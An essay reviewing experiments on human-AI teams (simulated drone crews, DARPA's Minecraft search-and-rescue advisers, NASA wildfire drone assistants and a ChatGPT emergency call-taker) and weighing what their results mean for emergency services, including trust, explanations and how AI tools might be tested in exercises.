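*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) tested teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer took the pictures. Each had information the others needed, and they could communicate only by typing. The pilot was an AI system in ten teams; a novice, like the other two members, in another ten; and in the last ten an experimenter who followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right moment. Every team flew five missions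 of up to 40 minutes.

The AI pilot ran on about 2,400 rules that imitated human thinking, and it was poor at reading messages. The researchers gave its human teammates sample messages to copy and warned them that it probably wouldn't recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the target "H-area". Current language models can easily handle such a typo.

| Measure | Novice pilot | AI pilot | Expert pilot |
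|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing each target | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.26 | 2.25 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |

The teams with an AI pilot did about as well overall as those with a novice, and their slightly higher mission score could be due to chance. The AI flew worse than the novices, and its teams were slower to get a good photograph at each target. Yet in earlier test runs with simple software teammates, it had scored 889 as a pilot, well above the human average. An AI's score on its own part of a task may be a poor guide to how well it will perform with people.

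Even the score of 293 overstates the AI pilot's performance. In 4 of 50 missions, it stopped responding although its teammates were writing clear messages. The researchers treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. That is reasonable for studying teamwork, but an emergency service would have to count those failures.

Awareness was measured with staged disruptions, such as a new target that appeared during a mission. The odds that a team with an AI pilot handled a disruption were about a seventh of those for a team with an expert. For example, if the experts' teams had handled 80% of disruptions, the novices' teams would have handled about 49% and the AI's teams about 37%. The experts' lead is too large to put down to chance, but the gap between the novices' and the AI's teams is not.

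Cooke and colleagues also counted how often members offered information unasked ("pushing") and how often they requested it ("pulling"). The counts suggest that the teams with an AI simply communicated less, although Cooke and colleagues conclude that these teams did more pulling than pushing. The AI teams sent the fewest status updates, and at first they asked far fewer questions about one another's status than the novices' teams did (5.5 against 14.2). By the last mission the novices' teams asked only half as many as they had at first, presumably because they had learned to anticipate what others needed, while the number barely changed in the AI teams. The published counts cover whole teams, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the AI and how much from people who saw little point in chatting to it.

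*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, another analysis of this kind of team, found that teams with an AI pilot reorganised themselves less when conditions changed.

The results from the teams with an expert are the most useful for emergency services. The other two members of those teams were still novices, and the expert mostly made sure that information moved on time, much as a good liaison officer does. Researchers could now repeat the experiment with a language model as pilot, instructed to volunteer the information its teammates will need next, to test whether an AI can do this part of the expert's job.

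Results were more favorable to AI in another simulation, described in *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), where teams sent police, fire and hazardous-materials units to a series of emergencies. Mixed teams of people and AI had higher scores and better team awareness than all-human teams, and all-AI teams did best. This suggests that the task suited software, since a program can calculate the right units for each incident. How well members felt they were thinking as a team did not predict how well they performed.

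### Advisers in a collapsed building

The National Academies committee listed as an open question whether an AI system does better if it is aware of the state of its human teammates. A programme on this by the US defence research agency DARPA, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* (ASIST), aimed to give machines the basic social skills to work out what the people around them are trying to do. According to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the four-year programme produced data from 1,160 games, the largest public collection on human-AI teams at the time.

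In the programme's third study, teams of three searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A medic could identify injuries, an engineer could clear rubble, and a transporter could detect victims behind doors and carry them fastest. Each team had one of six AI advisers built by different research groups. The adviser had data on everything the players did and saw, but was not given the victims' locations in advance. It could send text messages to one, two or all three players.

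Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, sorted the messages by content and compared them with how well the teams did.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as where a victim is | 3% | +0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time left | 7% | +0.25 |
| Motivation, such as praise | 30% | −0.24 |

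In one game, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 messages praising the team for adapting its behaviour. This gave players good reason to stop reading its messages.

Response teams most need the type of message that is rarest in the table. One message suggested that a player tell teammates about a shortcut if they didn't know of it yet. A prompt like that could have led the operations chief to phone the bridge engineer. But with a correlation of 0.32, the share of such messages accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The advisers also differed in other ways, and teams may have received more encouragement because they were struggling. To show that the content made the difference, researchers would need to give the same adviser different kinds of message in an experiment.

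Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, built an adviser that tracked only qualities such as coordination and motivation and had no information about the building or the victims. They say its model involved "significant guesswork". The 13 teams that worked with it had the worst mission scores of any group, although it had the best results for collective effort. Its advice may not have caused the low mission scores, because those teams had also started with lower scores for gaming skill and this adviser sent the fewest messages.

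The adviser sent one of its messages when a player had ignored at least two requests from a teammate. Ignored requests became less frequent afterwards in 12 of 18 games. This is encouraging, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, chance alone would produce a decrease in 12 or more games about 12% of the time. The adviser also sent the message only when a player had been ignoring requests, so some improvement was likely anyway.

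The programme's most surprising result was that, across all its experiments, teams with a human adviser did not do significantly better than teams with no adviser. This is a reason for some caution about the intelligence specialist that Citygate proposed after the Eaton fire. However, three players in a short game can keep track of most of what happens themselves, which command at the Eaton fire could not do, so an adviser has much more to add at a fire like that.

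### NASA's wildfire drones

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a 2024 NASA experiment in which ten certified drone pilots managed four simulated drones that were mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with an AI assistant and two without. The assistant showed a score for the risk to the mission, sent a message when the score changed and recommended what to do. In one type of trial, one drone's battery began to drain too fast, and in the other, the weather turned bad for all four drones.

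The researchers report no significant differences in performance, workload, awareness or trust. The pilots' ratings of their own awareness averaged 27.25 out of 46 with the assistant and 27.40 without it.

What the pilots did looks very different.

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| One battery draining | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather for all drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

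The paper gives no statistical test of these counts, but a simple one is possible. In the battery trials, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, each of those eight results would have been equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time. The assistant probably did help pilots notice a failing battery, but the study was too small to show much about anything else.

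The ratings did not show it because most pilots without the assistant never noticed the problem. A pilot who thinks all four drones are fine has no reason to rate his awareness low. The Belgian experiment with crisis teams has the same weakness, since it also relied on ratings. Dulchinos and colleagues accept that their scale may not have been sensitive enough. An emergency service that tests an AI tool should count missed events as well as asking staff to rate their awareness.

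It is less clear how much of the benefit came from AI. The assistant's messages and recommendations were scripted by the researchers, and an ordinary low-battery alarm might have worked as well. Nine of the ten pilots took the assistant's recommendations, and the other acted before the recommendation arrived. But the advice was always sensible, so the experiment could not show whether pilots would have followed bad advice.

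### Trusting the advice too much or too little

People can make mistakes with an AI adviser by following it when it is wrong or ignoring it when it is right. To measure both kinds of mistake, researchers have to include some wrong advice and count how often each occurs. Asking people how much they trust the AI is not enough.

Grace, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, put a language model in charge of a first aid response. Twenty-five people with no first aid training each entered a cubicle where a mannequin was bleeding heavily from the shoulder. A phone rang, and ChatGPT spoke to them as an American emergency call-taker. The researchers had told it to ask questions and give short, authoritative instructions.

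Only five people did what was needed to control the bleeding. These five rated their trust in the AI at 18 out of 25 on average, and the twenty who failed rated it at 18.6. Participants said things like "I trusted it right away". They never gave the AI an instruction, and only 11% of their turns in the conversation included a question.

The AI told almost everyone to press on the wound, but it told only 72% to keep pressing. In one conversation it asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing, and the caller said no. The AI moved on to the bleeding, and its only later advice about breathing was to keep monitoring it. It then said goodbye, although the caller had reported that the bleeding was not slowing.

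The twenty failures were not all the AI's fault. People who failed had received much the same instructions as people who succeeded, and part of the difference was whether they pressed hard enough and kept going. The AI couldn't see the wound, so it had to rely on callers' descriptions. The study had no group with a human call-taker, so we can't tell whether one would have done better. A current model would probably give more complete instructions than the one tested in early 2024, but participants would still have no way to tell good advice from bad.

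Emergency professionals know more than these callers, but they can also lose track of events when a machine does the monitoring. In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships*, Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, who designed a drone display with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, describe operators who fall "out of the loop" because they rely on automation and stop monitoring it. Such operators are poorly prepared to take over in a crisis. A handover can surprise even an attentive operator. During the team's earlier work, software was flying a drone while the throttle on the operator's handset was in its lowest position. Nobody noticed because the throttle had no effect while the software was in control. When the operator took over, the drone fell 30 metres and broke.

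Trust is sometimes a useful guide. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance in the drone task, where an experimenter pretended to be the AI pilot. Participants could see whether each photograph came out, so they had something to base their trust on, whereas the callers had only one emergency and little idea how it was going.

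Forecasters are even better off because they learn within days whether a model was right. During Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, the National Hurricane Center's forecaster leaned towards the DeepMind model because it had done well that season. Fire commanders rarely get such a record, because large fires are uncommon and a forecast changes how people respond to them.

The best-known evidence on ignoring good advice comes from laboratory experiments. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. If an AI wrongly predicts that a fire will reach a town, an emergency officer could easily distrust its next forecast, even if the AI is still right more often than she is. The participants in the experiments were not emergency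 staff, and most had little at stake, so the size of the effect in a command post is uncertain.

Explaining the AI's recommendations might help. The NASA pilots could type "why" to see the reason for a recommendation, and several wanted the reason without having to ask. The study did not test whether reasons led to better decisions. In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation therefore helps most when it contains something the reader can check. For example, a commander who is told that a flood model last had a gauge reading at midnight can look at the gauge, but one who is told only that the river will top the embankment because the model expects heavy rain has to take the forecast on trust.

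The evidence for showing uncertainty is better. In experiments that the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, participants played managers who had to decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. The task is almost the same as deciding whether to close a bridge under the cost-loss rule. Giving a probability also makes a wrong forecast less damaging, because a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of freezing has not obviously failed when the road stays clear.

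Grace and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI call-takers, such as a confidence score or a prompt to check the gauze again, but have not tested them. The prompt looks more promising, because a person with both hands on a wound may have no attention left for a confidence score.

### How far does this carry over to real emergencies?

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments published before April 2025 and sorted most of them into five types of team. The last column of the table gives an imagined emergency job for each type.

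| Type | Studies | How the team works | A similar job in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI recommends and one person decides | A forecaster checks an AI's storm track |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs talk freely | A drone crew has an AI pilot |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person directs one AI, and each needs the other | A firefighter directs a search drone |
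| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job as equals | A rescuer and a robot share out the rooms to search |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job as equals | Analysts and an AI grade photographs of damage together |

Hughes and Habli argue that findings from one type are unlikely to apply to a type with a different structure. If so, the NASA result should apply best to jobs in which one person watches many things at once. Emergency services have many such jobs, including plotting reports, which Citygate's intelligence specialist would do.

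The experiments are much less like a whole emergency response. In 34 of them, one person worked with one AI, and none combined several people with several AIs. Only five concerned disasters. In 52, people worked on problems with a predetermined right answer, while 29 included problems without one. In a real emergency, the facts can remain disputed long afterward. Investigators who had a year to study the records of the Eaton fire still disagreed about when it reached the west.

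Two gaps in the experiments matter more than the size of the teams. None of the 54 experiments involved negotiation between members with opposing interests, although fire and police officers negotiate whenever they argue over the size of a cordon. None involved pooled work either, although the command teams in Utrecht mostly ended up working that way. An AI that passed news between teams might help most with pooled work.

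The review included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed work under names such as "human-autonomy teaming". One researcher sorted the papers and had to stretch categories designed for human teams. These limits make the exact counts less certain, but they would not explain why negotiation is missing altogether.

The experiments realistically use new teams of strangers, since emergency teams often form overnight. But responders have years of training in their jobs, and students in a laboratory don't, so an AI that outperforms a novice pilot might add little to an experienced crew. On the other hand, messages can get lost in many more places in a real response than in a team of three, so an AI that relayed them reliably could help more there than these experiments suggest. It could also do more harm, because if six agencies read the same AI summary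 and it contains a mistake, they will all have the same wrong information, and no disagreement between them will reveal it.

Emergency services could test this in exercises they already hold. The organisers would give one participant a fact that somebody in another agency needs, such as branches against a pier, and record whether the person who needs it acts on it in time. They would run exercises with and without an AI that reads the radio traffic and suggests who should hear what. If the right person acted on half of the planted facts without the AI and 70% with it, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 planted facts in each condition, or 18 exercises in total with ten facts each. Facts planted in the same exercise are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher, but several towns could share the work. The organisers should also have the AI send a few wrong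 messages and count how many people act on them without checking.
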